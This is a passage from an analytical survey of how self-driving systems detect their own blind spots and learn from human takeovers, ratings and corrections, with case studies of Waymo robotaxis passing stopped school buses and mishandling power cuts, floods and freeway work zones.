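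Two random forests learned from these labels to estimate risk. The machine drove unless its estimated risk was higher than the person's. On the highway, this rule performed about as well as a hand-off rule trained directly in the test world, and much better than the machine or the person driving alone.

Choosing the right features was essential. The researchers put green trees in the machine's training world and red ones everywhere else. When they skipped feature selection, the software treated red trees as a sign of the machine's blind spots and gave the person control the whole time. A detector that reacts to anything unfamiliar would have the same problem on a real road, where there are many unfamiliar things, most of them harmless.

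The sharing rule also worked fairly well when the person made random mistakes, because it chose the machine wherever there was no sign of a machine blind spot. But it couldn't handle situations that were blind spots for both, such as an ambulance coming up among trucks. It could also switch drivers at every step, but a person who has been looking at a phone can't take over that quickly.

How well the results generalize depends on the features available to the software. Ramakrishnan and colleagues say that if a car's detector picked up only 30% of ambulances, their software could learn to hand over control for those, but the car would drive on as before for the other 70%.

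### Detectors that do without the watching person

In 2026, several research groups were still trying to predict when a driving system is about to fail, but they used labels from automatic measurements instead of a person's objections. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a small monitor attached to a finished driving policy, which stays unchanged, as in the blind spot method. The monitor reads the policy's internal representations of other road users, the car itself and the map, and learns from closed-loop tests which patterns come shortly before a serious failure.

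A policy's internal workings seem likely to contain warnings that its output doesn't. Advani, Hogale and Kumar tested this in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026), using VAD, an end-to-end planner, and recorded drives from the public nuScenes dataset. They counted a planned path as a failure if it was on average more than two metres from the recorded one.

A monitor that used 512 numbers from inside the planner had an AUROC of 0.868. AUROC is the chance that a monitor rates a random failure as riskier than a random success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A second monitor used only 24 numbers describing the car's own motion, the navigation command and the planned path, and it scored 0.924. Adding the internal numbers brought no clear improvement.

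The comparison could be unfair because the definition of failure includes the planned path. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated it with failures such as coming too close to another road user or touching the edge of the road, and access to the network's internals still gave no measurable benefit. They also note that the car's own motion is unusually informative in nuScenes, so the result may not hold elsewhere. Still, it is encouraging because it suggests that a regulator or independent tester could build a decent failure monitor without seeing inside the network.

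For the ambulance, the source of the labels matters more. A two-metre gap from the recorded path is an action mismatch, and it is as noisy as a demonstration because the human driver may have moved over to give way to an ambulance or just to avoid a puddle.

Advani and colleagues also tested monitors that need no failure labels and instead flag unusual internal states. On LaneSegNet, a network that draws lane maps from camera images, these scored between 0.636 and 0.729, while monitors trained on known failures and using the same kind of internal data scored up to 0.780. One that used only the finished map scored 0.825. Even after it rejected the 40% of frames it rated riskiest, 23% of the remaining maps had lanes misplaced by more than half a metre on average. A monitor that looks for unusual states also has little to detect when the system perceives the ambulance as an ordinary white car.

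*AutoAgent0* (2026) takes the person out of the response as well. It describes a layer around the driving policy that checks each proposed path against safety criteria and switches to a fallback policy if none passes. The fallback is meant for situations that training covered poorly, where the policy may keep proposing unsafe paths or stop making progress. It can respond much faster than a remote assistant. But someone has to write the criteria, and a car that keeps its lane at a steady speed in front of an ambulance would probably pass any collision check.

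Such monitors are still needed even when policies drive better in ordinary traffic. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, warn that strong results in ordinary scenes can hide unsafe rules of thumb. They examine whether policies that improve with more data are getting better at predicting where other vehicles will go.

*When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) also offers a theoretical model of learning about things one didn't know existed. A learning program starts with a list of known states and adds any new state it reaches. The model assumes that unknown states are, with high probability, worth less than the average known one, so exploring them carries a risk. This would suit a car that registers a flooded street as something new, but not the car in the ambulance example, which can meet ambulances for years and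 record each of them as a white car unless a person objects.

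## How do human corrections and ratings change the way a car drives?

When a person objects to something a car did, the developer gets a record of the mistake, but the car's driving doesn't change until someone trains the driving policy on that record. Methods for this training were first developed to fix imitation learning, which produces policies that tend to go off course even in ordinary traffic.

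### Why copied driving drifts

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a formula for how badly an imitating policy's errors can compound. If the policy errs with probability ε at each step in the situations its teacher meets, the expected number of errors over T steps can reach T²ε, rather than Tε, because each error can carry the policy into unfamiliar situations where it errs again.

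Suppose a policy makes ten decisions a second and gets one in 1,000 wrong. It makes 600 decisions in a minute, so Tε is 0.6 and T²ε is 360. If it never recovers from its first error, it will be wrong on about 150 of those 600 decisions on average.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The policy first learns from the teacher's demonstrations. It then drives by itself, and the teacher says what they would have done in each situation it reached. The developer adds these answers to the training data, retrains the policy on all the data, and repeats the process. The data then include the situations that the policy's own errors lead to.

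With DAgger, the number of errors can grow in proportion to the number of time steps, T, instead of T², provided that the teacher could recover quickly from any single mistake. That assumption is reasonable for a car that has drifted half a metre, but not for one that has hit somebody. Ross and colleagues tested the method on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros., where crashes injure nobody.

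### Letting the person decide when to take over

DAgger is awkward for a human teacher. In one version, the car records how the person turns the wheel but does not respond. In another, a weighted random choice at every step determines whether the person or the policy controls the car. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that this feels like a lag in the controls, so people over-correct and the recorded steering gets worse.

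In the human-gated version, the policy drives until a person judges the situation unsafe. The person then takes over, brings the car back to safety and returns control. Only this recovery driving goes into the training data. The method therefore relies on somebody who can recognise danger and react quickly.

Kelly and colleagues tested human-gated training on a two-lane road where the car had to weave between parked vehicles. Each policy first learned to copy human driving from 10,000 labelled moments, then went through five rounds of training that each added about 2,000 more. In simulation, the human-gated policy learned faster and more steadily than the alternatives, judged by how often it left the road or hit something. DAgger's policy became unstable in the later rounds, when it was in control more of the time. The team also ran tests with a real car but simulated the road and parked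 vehicles. A second driver who could see the simulated scene supplied the corrections.

The person in these tests saw the whole scene, while the policy received only seven numbers, such as the car's speed and the distance to the next obstacle in each lane. A takeover for an ambulance therefore has the same problem as the blind-spot labels if the policy's input identifies the ambulance only as a large white vehicle.

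### Turning a takeover into a preference

When a person takes over from the car, they show how they would drive and that they rejected what the car was about to do. Preference learning uses both pieces of information, while copying the person's driving uses only the first.

The usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. It gives every manoeuvre a score, and the chance that a person prefers one manoeuvre to another depends on the difference between their scores:

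P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ in x) = exp(r(x, y⁺)) / [exp(r(x, y⁺)) + exp(r(x, y⁻))] = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here x is the situation, y⁺ and y⁻ are the two manoeuvres, and r is the score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%.

A developer could train a separate network to estimate r and then use it as the reward in reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from language models, skips that step and calculates the score from the policy's own probabilities. For each pair, training reduces this loss:

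loss = −log σ(β × [log(π_θ(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π_θ(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x))])

π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the policy in training chooses manoeuvre y in situation x, and θ stands for its adjustable parameters. π_ref is a frozen copy of the policy from before this training. The constant β sets how much a change in the probabilities counts. With a small β, the policy has to move further from the frozen copy before the loss levels off.

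For example, a safety driver might take over to let an ambulance past. The preferred trajectory y⁺ is the driver's, onto the shoulder, and the rejected trajectory y⁻ is the one the policy had planned, straight on at the same speed. Before training, the policy assigns a probability of 1% to pulling over and 60% to driving on. Both ratios of current to original probability are 1, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. After some training, the probabilities are 4% and 30%. The ratios are now 4 and 0.5, and with β at 0.1 the loss is 0.59.

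Although the loss has fallen, the policy is still far more likely to drive on than to pull over. Worse, the loss can fall even when the right manoeuvre becomes less likely. If the probability of pulling over drops from 1% to 0.5% and the probability of driving on drops from 60% to 6%, the loss still falls, but the car may have become more likely to brake in the middle of the lane.

### Getting more from each takeover

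*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) describes one way to collect such pairs from people supervising a robot. While the person is in control, the policy keeps predicting actions, but the robot doesn't execute them. The software treats these predictions as rejected and pairs each one with the actions that the robot executed next. It leaves out predictions that the person accepted when handing back control.

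A takeover may also provide information about the situations it prevented. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes a system that shows the supervisor where the car is heading over the next second. If the person intervenes, the software records the person's action as preferred and the policy's as rejected, both at that moment and in the next few predicted situations. This resembles the blind-spot researchers' method of marking predicted situations as unacceptable, but here the policy also learns what to do instead.

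The person never acted in those predicted situations, so the labels become less reliable the further ahead they go. In the MetaDrive simulator, extending the labels four steps ahead (0.4 seconds) worked best. With fewer steps, the labels covered too few risky situations, and with more steps, they applied the person's action where it no longer fitted.

Cai and colleagues compared their method with others in experiments where real people used a gamepad. The policies in every row of the table except the last were trained for 10,000 steps. The policies then drove alone on test roads.

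| Training method | Steps driven by a person | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive preference learning | 2,900 | 76% |
| Proxy value propagation | 4,900 | 46% |
| Thrifty-DAgger | 3,200 | 45% |
| Ensemble-DAgger | 3,800 | 36% |
| Plain imitation | 20,000 | 0% |

The human driver succeeded 95% of the time. The 2,900 steps amount to less than five minutes of simulated driving. But the policy received the state of the traffic as a list of numbers rather than camera images, and the method assumes the person always knows the right response.

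In a further experiment, where a trained program replaced the person, preferences weren't enough by themselves. The policy succeeded on 4% of drives when trained with the preference loss alone, 42% with ordinary imitation of the corrections alone, and 81% with both. Cai and colleagues explain that imitation keeps the policy from straying too far from the demonstrated driving.

### Takeovers in virtual reality

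Fang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *CoReVLA*, applied preference training to a much larger model, which reasons in words about camera images before choosing an action. They first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model for images and text, on 70 gigabytes of questions and answers about driving. The model then drove in a simulator until it crashed or got stuck. The team replayed those scenes to a person wearing a virtual-reality headset, who watched the model drive and took over when the situation became dangerous.

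In one scene, the car ahead changed lanes on a rainy road, revealing a broken-down vehicle. The model treated the lane change as a sign of free space, kept its speed and braked too late. Training used the person's response as the preferred manoeuvre and the model's as the rejected one. Afterwards, the model changed lanes early enough to avoid the collision.

The team tested the model on Bench2Drive, a set of closed-loop simulation tests. Its driving score, which takes infractions into account, rose from 53.3 to 72.2, and the share of drives it completed successfully rose from 20% to 50%. Two other large vision-language models, Impromptu and InternVL, completed none. Among the earlier systems in the comparison, DriveAdapter had the best driving score, at 64.2, and DriveTransformer-Large had the best success rate, at 35%.

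The lead over those earlier systems is doubtful. Fang and colleagues ran their own model on a subset called Dev10, but the figures for DriveAdapter and DriveTransformer-Large are not marked as coming from that subset. If Dev10 contains ten routes, as its name suggests, the improvement from 20% to 50% amounts to three more successful drives. The paper's main text doesn't state how many takeovers the training used, or compare preference training with imitating the same takeovers. The result suggests that the takeovers helped, but doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning preferences.

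One example suggests that a correction can carry over to new scenes. In a replay, the driver slowed beside thick roadside vegetation before a pedestrian appeared. The retrained model later slowed in a Bench2Drive scene where a stopped vehicle hid the pedestrian.

### A car that asks its teacher

All of this requires someone to watch the car. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) replace that person with a rule that determines when the policy needs help. Their system, SAGE-RL, uses a learned model to predict the next few steps. It calculates a risk signal, called "fear", from the predicted chance of a safety violation and the model's uncertainty. A second signal, "curiosity", measures how far the model's last prediction was from what happened.

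The system hands control to an expert when fear exceeds a threshold, and the threshold falls when curiosity is high. The same predicted risk may therefore cause a handover on an unfamiliar road but not on a familiar one. The policy later imitates the expert's actions, giving more weight to those it estimates were better than its own.

In a test in the CARLA simulator, a pedestrian hidden by a parked truck stepped out from in front of it. The expert was a program trained with HG-DAgger on human driving and corrections, so people had shaped its responses but did not give them live. A policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning hit the pedestrian in early encounters and still had similar collisions after extended training. SAGE-RL learned to leave more time before a possible collision, and its driving became smoother.

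Repeated exposure to the hazard in simulation was not enough for the ordinary policy, even though collisions were penalised. An expert's example of a good response seems to have helped SAGE-RL find behaviour that trial and error had missed. However, SAGE-RL also differed from the ordinary policy in its safety penalties and its use of predicted futures, so the example may not be the only reason it did better.

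Hu and colleagues also tested SAGE-RL indoors on a small wheeled vehicle travelling at about 0.4 metres a second. In one scenario it had to pass through a narrow gap, in another it had to go around a barrier, and in two others it had to avoid a moving obstacle. Each method had 20 runs per scenario. SAGE-RL succeeded in all 80 runs, HG-DAgger in 70 and a conventional route planner in 58. In one scenario, the expert usually stopped for the moving obstacle. SAGE-RL also learns from rewards, which allowed it to improve on the expert, and after several rounds of training it found a way to pass behind the obstacle.

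The handover rule doesn't help if the prediction model treats an ambulance as an ordinary car and predicts no collision, because fear then stays low. Curiosity might rise if the ambulance moved unusually, but an ambulance waiting behind the car would do little to raise it.

### Scoring rare situations by hand

Xu and colleagues searched Waymo's logs to build a dataset of 4,021 clips of rare situations, and the published ratings cover the 479 clips used for validation. Raters first found the earliest moment when the hazard was visible and a driving decision was needed. A model then proposed up to 64 paths from that point, and software reduced them to a varied selection, usually fewer than 12. The raters picked three of these to score, including at least one that was safe and feasible.

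A new system will rarely propose exactly one of the three rated paths. The rater feedback score therefore gives credit for being close to one. It compares positions 3 and 5 seconds ahead, using this formula for each rated path:

score = s × 0.1^max(max(Δ_lng/τ_lng, Δ_lat/τ_lat) − 1, 0)

Here s is the raters' mark for the path, Δ_lng is the distance between the two positions along the direction of travel, and Δ_lat is the sideways distance. The tolerances τ_lng and τ_lat are 4 metres and 1 metre at 3 seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres at 5 seconds. They shrink at speeds below 11 metres a second, to half their size at walking pace. The new path gets the full mark if it stays within the tolerances, and the mark falls quickly outside them.

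For example, raters might give a score of 10 to a path that pulls over for an ambulance. At normal speed, a system's path is 1.5 metres to one side of the rated path after 3 seconds and within tolerance after 5. The first position earns 10 × 0.1^0.5, or about 3.2, and the second earns 10. If the other rated paths are far away, the final score is the average of the two, 6.6.

The scoring program takes the best match among the three rated paths at each of two times, averages the two results, and raises any score below 4 to 4. This floor hides differences between bad paths. A car that turns right where all the rated paths turn left gets a 4, and a car that drives into a crowd might get the same score.

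Ratings change how a car drives when developers use them as a reward in training. Poutine, an entry in Waymo's public contest, used ratings as the reward in reinforcement learning and scored 7.99. AutoVLA, which used closeness to the recorded human path as its reward, scored 7.56. Xu and colleagues report that Poutine gained more from reinforcement learning and attribute this mainly to the reward. However, the two systems also trained on different data, and Poutine was trained on the same measure used to score it, so its higher score is not independent evidence of safer driving.

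### Top marks for dangerous paths

In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined what these scores miss. They argue that simulation benchmarks are saturated, meaning that leading systems score close to human drivers, or even above them, so the scores no longer separate good systems from bad ones. Part of the reason is that a car in simulated traffic can make a mistake, such as accelerating when it should yield, and still avoid a collision.

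Annotators judged whether a system's path added any danger compared with the recorded driver's path in 151 scenes selected from Waymo's validation set. The study's own reconstruction of Poutine added danger in 65% of scenes, and another system, RAP, did so in 51%. The rater score was a poor guide to this danger. Of the paths in the highest of ten rater-score bands, 40% still added danger.

Some errors came from the ratings themselves. In one scene, the recorded driver yielded to a cyclist, but raters gave a 10 to a path that did not yield, so a system that followed that path also scored 10. In another scene, a path heading for the edge of the road got a perfect score because the distance formula worked poorly on a sharp turn.

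These examples are convincing, but the 65% figure should be interpreted cautiously. Annotators had to report any plausible added risk, including possible future ones. The team classified about half of Poutine's threats as low-quality driving. Threats of collision appeared in 17% of Poutine's paths and 9% of RAP's. Three of the five annotators were researchers on the project, and the two outsiders agreed less often with each other and with the researchers. One researcher knew the full list of threats, while the other two became consistent only after the team added more examples to the instructions.

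Sun and colleagues also propose replacing the rater score with their own measure. They argue that it is more stable because the scenes with added threats overlapped by 73% between Poutine and RAP, while the worst tenth of scenes by rater score overlapped by only 25%. But sets that include more than half of all scenes overlap heavily by chance, so this comparison favours their measure. The evidence is good enough to reject a high rater score as proof of safety, but it doesn't establish that the new measure should replace it.

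### Two hundred clips among a million

Even excellent corrections can have almost no effect if a developer adds them to a large dataset. Say that 200 of a million training clips are corrected ones. They make up 0.02% of the data, so a training batch of 256 clips contains one of them about every 20 batches. If the developer wants them to fill 5% of training, each must count w times as much as an ordinary clip:

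200w / (200w + 999,800) = 0.05, so w ≈ 263

Each corrected clip now appears about 260 times as often as an ordinary one. The network can therefore overfit by learning details peculiar to those clips, such as the wet street where most of the takeovers happened. If the 200 clips come from only 40 encounters, repeating them still gives the network only 40 separate examples to generalise from.

The weighting also makes the hazard appear more common than it is. If one large white vehicle in 1,000 is an ambulance, counting each ambulance 263 times makes it look like one in five. An imitation-learning policy that can't tell ambulances from vans would then assign a probability of about 20% to pulling over whenever it is beside a van. Weighting helps only if the policy's input distinguishes the two, for example by including flashing lights over several frames.

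Training on the 200 clips alone would be faster, but the policy might forget how to merge or wait at a junction, because nothing in the clips would penalise it for getting worse at ordinary driving. DPO's frozen copy offers limited protection, because the loss compares the policy with that copy only in the situations included in the pairs. Fang and colleagues restricted their initial training on driving questions to a small set of added parameters, which limits how much a model can change. The straightforward protection is to keep plenty of ordinary driving in the training data, but adding more of it dilutes the corrections again.

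### When the person is inside the simulator too

Much of this human feedback comes from simulators. Cai and colleagues' volunteers held gamepads, and Fang and colleagues' driver wore a headset. Kelly and colleagues used a real car in one trial, but simulated both the road and the obstacles. One good reason to use simulation is that a person can let a virtual car get dangerously close to a pedestrian before intervening. This feedback can teach a driving policy how people respond to the hazards in the simulator.

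Human feedback can't reveal a problem that the simulator leaves out. In CoReVLA, the person saw only scenes in which the model had already crashed or become stuck. A car that kept moving slowly in front of an ambulance would have done neither, so nobody would have put on the headset to correct it.

Waymo's raters judged recordings of real scenes, and their instructions covered proper behaviour around emergency vehicles. But they could rate only scenes that the search rules had selected, and the other road users in a recording don't react to the proposed path. A rater can see that a path would block an ambulance, for example, but has to guess what the ambulance driver would do next.

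## What happened when robotaxis were corrected on public roads?

A school district in Austin, Texas, spent months objecting to Waymo's robotaxis driving past its stopped school buses. Waymo changed its software, filed a recall and collected new data, but its cars were still passing stopped buses eight weeks after the company finished installing the fix.

### What the bus cameras recorded

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that has its stop arm out and its lights flashing, and wait until it moves off. Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who don't, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The camera company filters the footage, the district's police decide which cases are violations, and the vehicle's registered owner, which is Waymo for its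 robotaxis, gets a citation by mail.

Cameras recorded Waymo cars passing Austin school buses from the first week of the school year, in August 2025. But Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that no bus driver told the district's police about them, and that the district reviewed its footage only after an incident in Atlanta.

On 22 September, a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. A local television station broadcast the video, and NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October. Investigators listed only this incident in NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), but they thought earlier ones were likely because Waymo's cars were covering about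 two million miles a week.

Waymo gave its own chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). On 22 September, its monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the stop arm had folded away. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events and found a cause. The company decided on 30 October to release a fix before the next scheduled update, and the cars received it in stages between 5 and 17 November.

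Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving safety, believes that Waymo acted only after public pressure began. He is scathing about the company throughout *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. The dates fit either account, because the Atlanta video also came out in September.

On 5 November, the first day of the rollout, Waymo assured Austin ISD that software updates were in place. The district replied on 20 November in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025) that it had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, five of them after Waymo's assurance. In one of those five, a Waymo car drove past a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo take its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and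 from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law.

These five violations are weaker evidence against the fix than the district thought. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the last of the 19 violations to 14 November, three days before the rollout ended, so the cars may still have been running the old software. The five violations do show that Waymo's assurance was premature.

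Waymo declined to suspend service during school hours. On 24 November, Tanya Topka of NHTSA emailed the company to ask whether it had suspended that service or planned to, and whether it would file a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo filed one on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said he believed the update had made the cars better than human drivers in this situation, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025).

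More violations followed on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* puts the total at 24 by then. Education Week (2026) gives 23 in its report on the NTSB's 23 January decision to investigate. The NTSB also lists an incident on 14 January.

### Why the cars drove on

Waymo designs its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. According to the recall report, a 20 August software release changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, a car could stop correctly for a school bus, calculate that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path.

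The rule that made the car move is sensible, because a robotaxi that is blocking an ambulance needs a rule like it. But it should not have overridden the requirement to stay stopped for a school bus, and the fix gives that requirement priority.

A stopped school bus is an obvious hazard for engineers to simulate. A closed-loop test in which the bus kept its stop arm out for half a minute might have exposed the fault before the release. The recall report does not explain why Waymo's testing missed it.

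Waymo's explanation also covers only some of the violations. Most cars received the August release in mid-September, but Austin's violations began in August. In Atlanta, the school system's six reported cases go back to May, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Waymo attributes only 12 citations to the behaviour, all from 25 September to 14 November.

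The videos support this. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* describes some cars that never stopped and others that passed the first stop arm, then braked abruptly beside the bus. Koopman also finds that the recall's explanation doesn't match the videos. He adds that a bus won't move until its driver has closed the door and turned off the signals, so the car has no reason to get out of its way.

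### Would more data on bus lights help?

In early December, Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, offered Waymo his buses and a parking lot for tests. Waymo brought two cars, and he supplied seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour session. Waymo described the session as data collection on "various light patterns and conditions". Hafezizadeh said two or three more violations followed, which would put the session in mid-December.

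Such data can teach a network to recognise a bus's signals, but it would do little about the fault in the recall, because a car with that fault had already stopped for the bus. The fix had to change the priority the software gave to moving out of the way.

More data on lights might be the right remedy for the cars that drove past without slowing, if they failed to recognise the signals, but Waymo hasn't published what those cars detected. A parking lot also leaves out much of what happens on a street, such as other drivers passing the bus while the robotaxi waits.

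The violations after the session don't prove that the data was useless, because Waymo was still reviewing it in January and the software on the road may not have learned anything from it yet.

Koopman takes the extra training data as a sign that Waymo was struggling. He speculates that the company had moved further towards end-to-end learning, which he expects to improve ordinary driving but make rare cases harder to fix. The recall report mentions only a change in how the cars predict other road users, so it neither confirms nor rules out such a move.

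Koopman's practical advice doesn't depend on that theory. He argues that until Waymo had a fix that worked, it should have removed stopped school buses from its cars' operational design domain, the conditions in which they are intended to work. It could have kept its cars away from known bus stops at the scheduled times, or treated every stopped school bus as if its signals were on. The district has had a bus-tracking app since 2016. Avoiding the stops would also have limited Waymo's service much less than the shutdown the district demanded, which covered about eight hours of every school day, including the rush hours.

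### A remote assistant answers "No"

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a westbound school bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. The road had five lanes and no divider. It was daylight and the weather was clear. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo was approaching from the other direction.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what happened next. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.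 Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

The software had handled the situation well until the assistant answered. It had stopped and asked for help when it was unsure. The NTSB has not yet established why the assistant got it wrong. The assistant may have had a poor view of the bus, for example, or misunderstood the question. Waymo claims that its cars disregard dangerous advice, but this car followed it.

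The November fix could not have prevented this. It stops a car from driving off to clear the way for a bus, but here the car drove off because a person had told it there was no bus with active signals. Better data on bus lights might have helped, since a car that had recognised the signals with confidence would not have needed a person's help.

The incident also shows a risk of training on human feedback. If a developer added the remote assistant's wrong answer to its training data unchecked, the cars would learn that they don't have to stop for a bus with flashing lights and both stop arms out. In Austin, the bus's cameras exposed the error, but most answers from remote assistants have no second record to check them against.

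### When too many cars ask at once

A few weeks earlier, a power cut in San Francisco had exposed another weakness of remote assistance. It hit nearly a third of the city on 20 December 2025 and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused its service in the area and had the cars pull over before returning them to their depots in waves.

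A rough calculation shows how quickly this can happen. If 70 assistants are on duty, the number Waymo gave for February 2026, and each needs 30 seconds per request, together they can answer 140 requests a minute. If 200 requests arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute, and after ten minutes 600 cars are waiting. The next car to send a request will wait more than four minutes, probably at a junction.

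The blind-spot researchers' method assigns each question a small, fixed penalty. That is reasonable when one car meets an ambulance, but during a power cut hundreds of cars ask at the same time, and each question lengthens the wait for the others.

Waiting cars can also trap each other. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) points to images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Someone may have to move certain cars before others, which is hard if remote assistants handle each car separately.

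Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the gridlock an "operational management failure". Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that the gridlock showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

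Waymo addressed this by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also gives people fewer chances to catch a mistake. Judging by the 7,000 crossings, the change is probably worthwhile for dark traffic lights. A similar change would be harder to justify for school buses, because the car in Austin was right to be unsure.

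### Do human drivers learn faster than the fleet?

"The Waymos were not learning," Travis Pickford of the district's police told the Texas Tribune. By comparison, he said, about 98% of human drivers cited for passing a school bus in the first semester did not receive a second citation.

This comparison is unfair to Waymo, because one driver meets few stopped buses and a fleet meets very many. Imagine that human drivers and robotaxis alike wrongly pass one stopped bus in 500, and that nobody learns anything from a citation. If a driver meets ten more stopped buses that semester, the chance of avoiding a second citation is:

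(499/500)¹⁰ ≈ 98%

Koopman puts Waymo's Austin fleet at 200 cars. If each of them also meets ten more buses, the fleet meets 2,000, and its chance of avoiding another citation is:

(499/500)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2%

The human drivers would seem to have learned their lesson and the fleet would seem incorrigible, although all of them drive equally badly.

Koopman instead compares individual vehicles. The 24 violations amount to 12% of Waymo's 200 cars, while he estimates that about 1% of Austin's human drivers were caught. But robotaxis spend much more of the day on the road. NHTSA's October 2025 figures of two million miles a week for about 2,000 vehicles work out to about 1,000 miles a week per car, perhaps four times what a private car covers. Adjusting for mileage would reduce Koopman's twelvefold gap to about threefold, which is still a bad result for Waymo, though all of these numbers are rough.

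Pickford's complaint is partly justified. Unlike human drivers, the cars in a fleet can all be corrected by a single update, so a fix for the right fault should reduce violations sharply. In Austin, violations fell from about 1.5 a week to at most five in the eight weeks after 17 November, or about 0.6 a week, and that period included school holidays. This is a small improvement for a fault that Waymo said it had fixed.

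On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether the recall's remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo completed the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency making the same point.

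The cases with published dates don't fit this description. All six in Atlanta and 19 of the 24 in Austin happened before 17 November 2025. Either NHTSA knows of many later incidents or it left out some of the earlier ones.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, because Austin's cameras had been catching its cars regularly. But it also suggests that citations continued for at least three months after the fix, so a later change, rather than the recall, may have stopped them. Waymo did not say how many stopped buses its cars had encountered since March, so the clean record is hard to interpret.

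### Flooded roads and freeway work zones

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and kept going.

Waymo restricted its service the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads that were likely to flood. It then recalled 3,791 vehicles, and was still developing a permanent fix when it submitted NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) on 6 May.

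Waymo could already simulate floods when its car failed to stop for one in San Antonio. Two months earlier, the company had shown a flooded cul-de-sac generated by its world model.

In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Restricting service protects people while engineers look for a fix and doesn't rely on the car's judgement, but it requires knowing where flooding will occur.

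Waymo restricted its freeway service, fixed the software, lifted the restrictions and then had to impose them again. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Waymo staff discussed the risks when freeway rides began in November 2025. Co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana called the Atlanta bus incident an "edge case" and said freeways had different ones. An engineering director gave construction and police activity as examples of what can differ on freeways.

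Both caused trouble within a year. The spring entries in this table come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) and its amended version.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars pass ramp closure signs and enter planned work zones |
| After 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has better information about closures |
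| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 17 June | Waymo files a recall of 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | The cars receive a software update |
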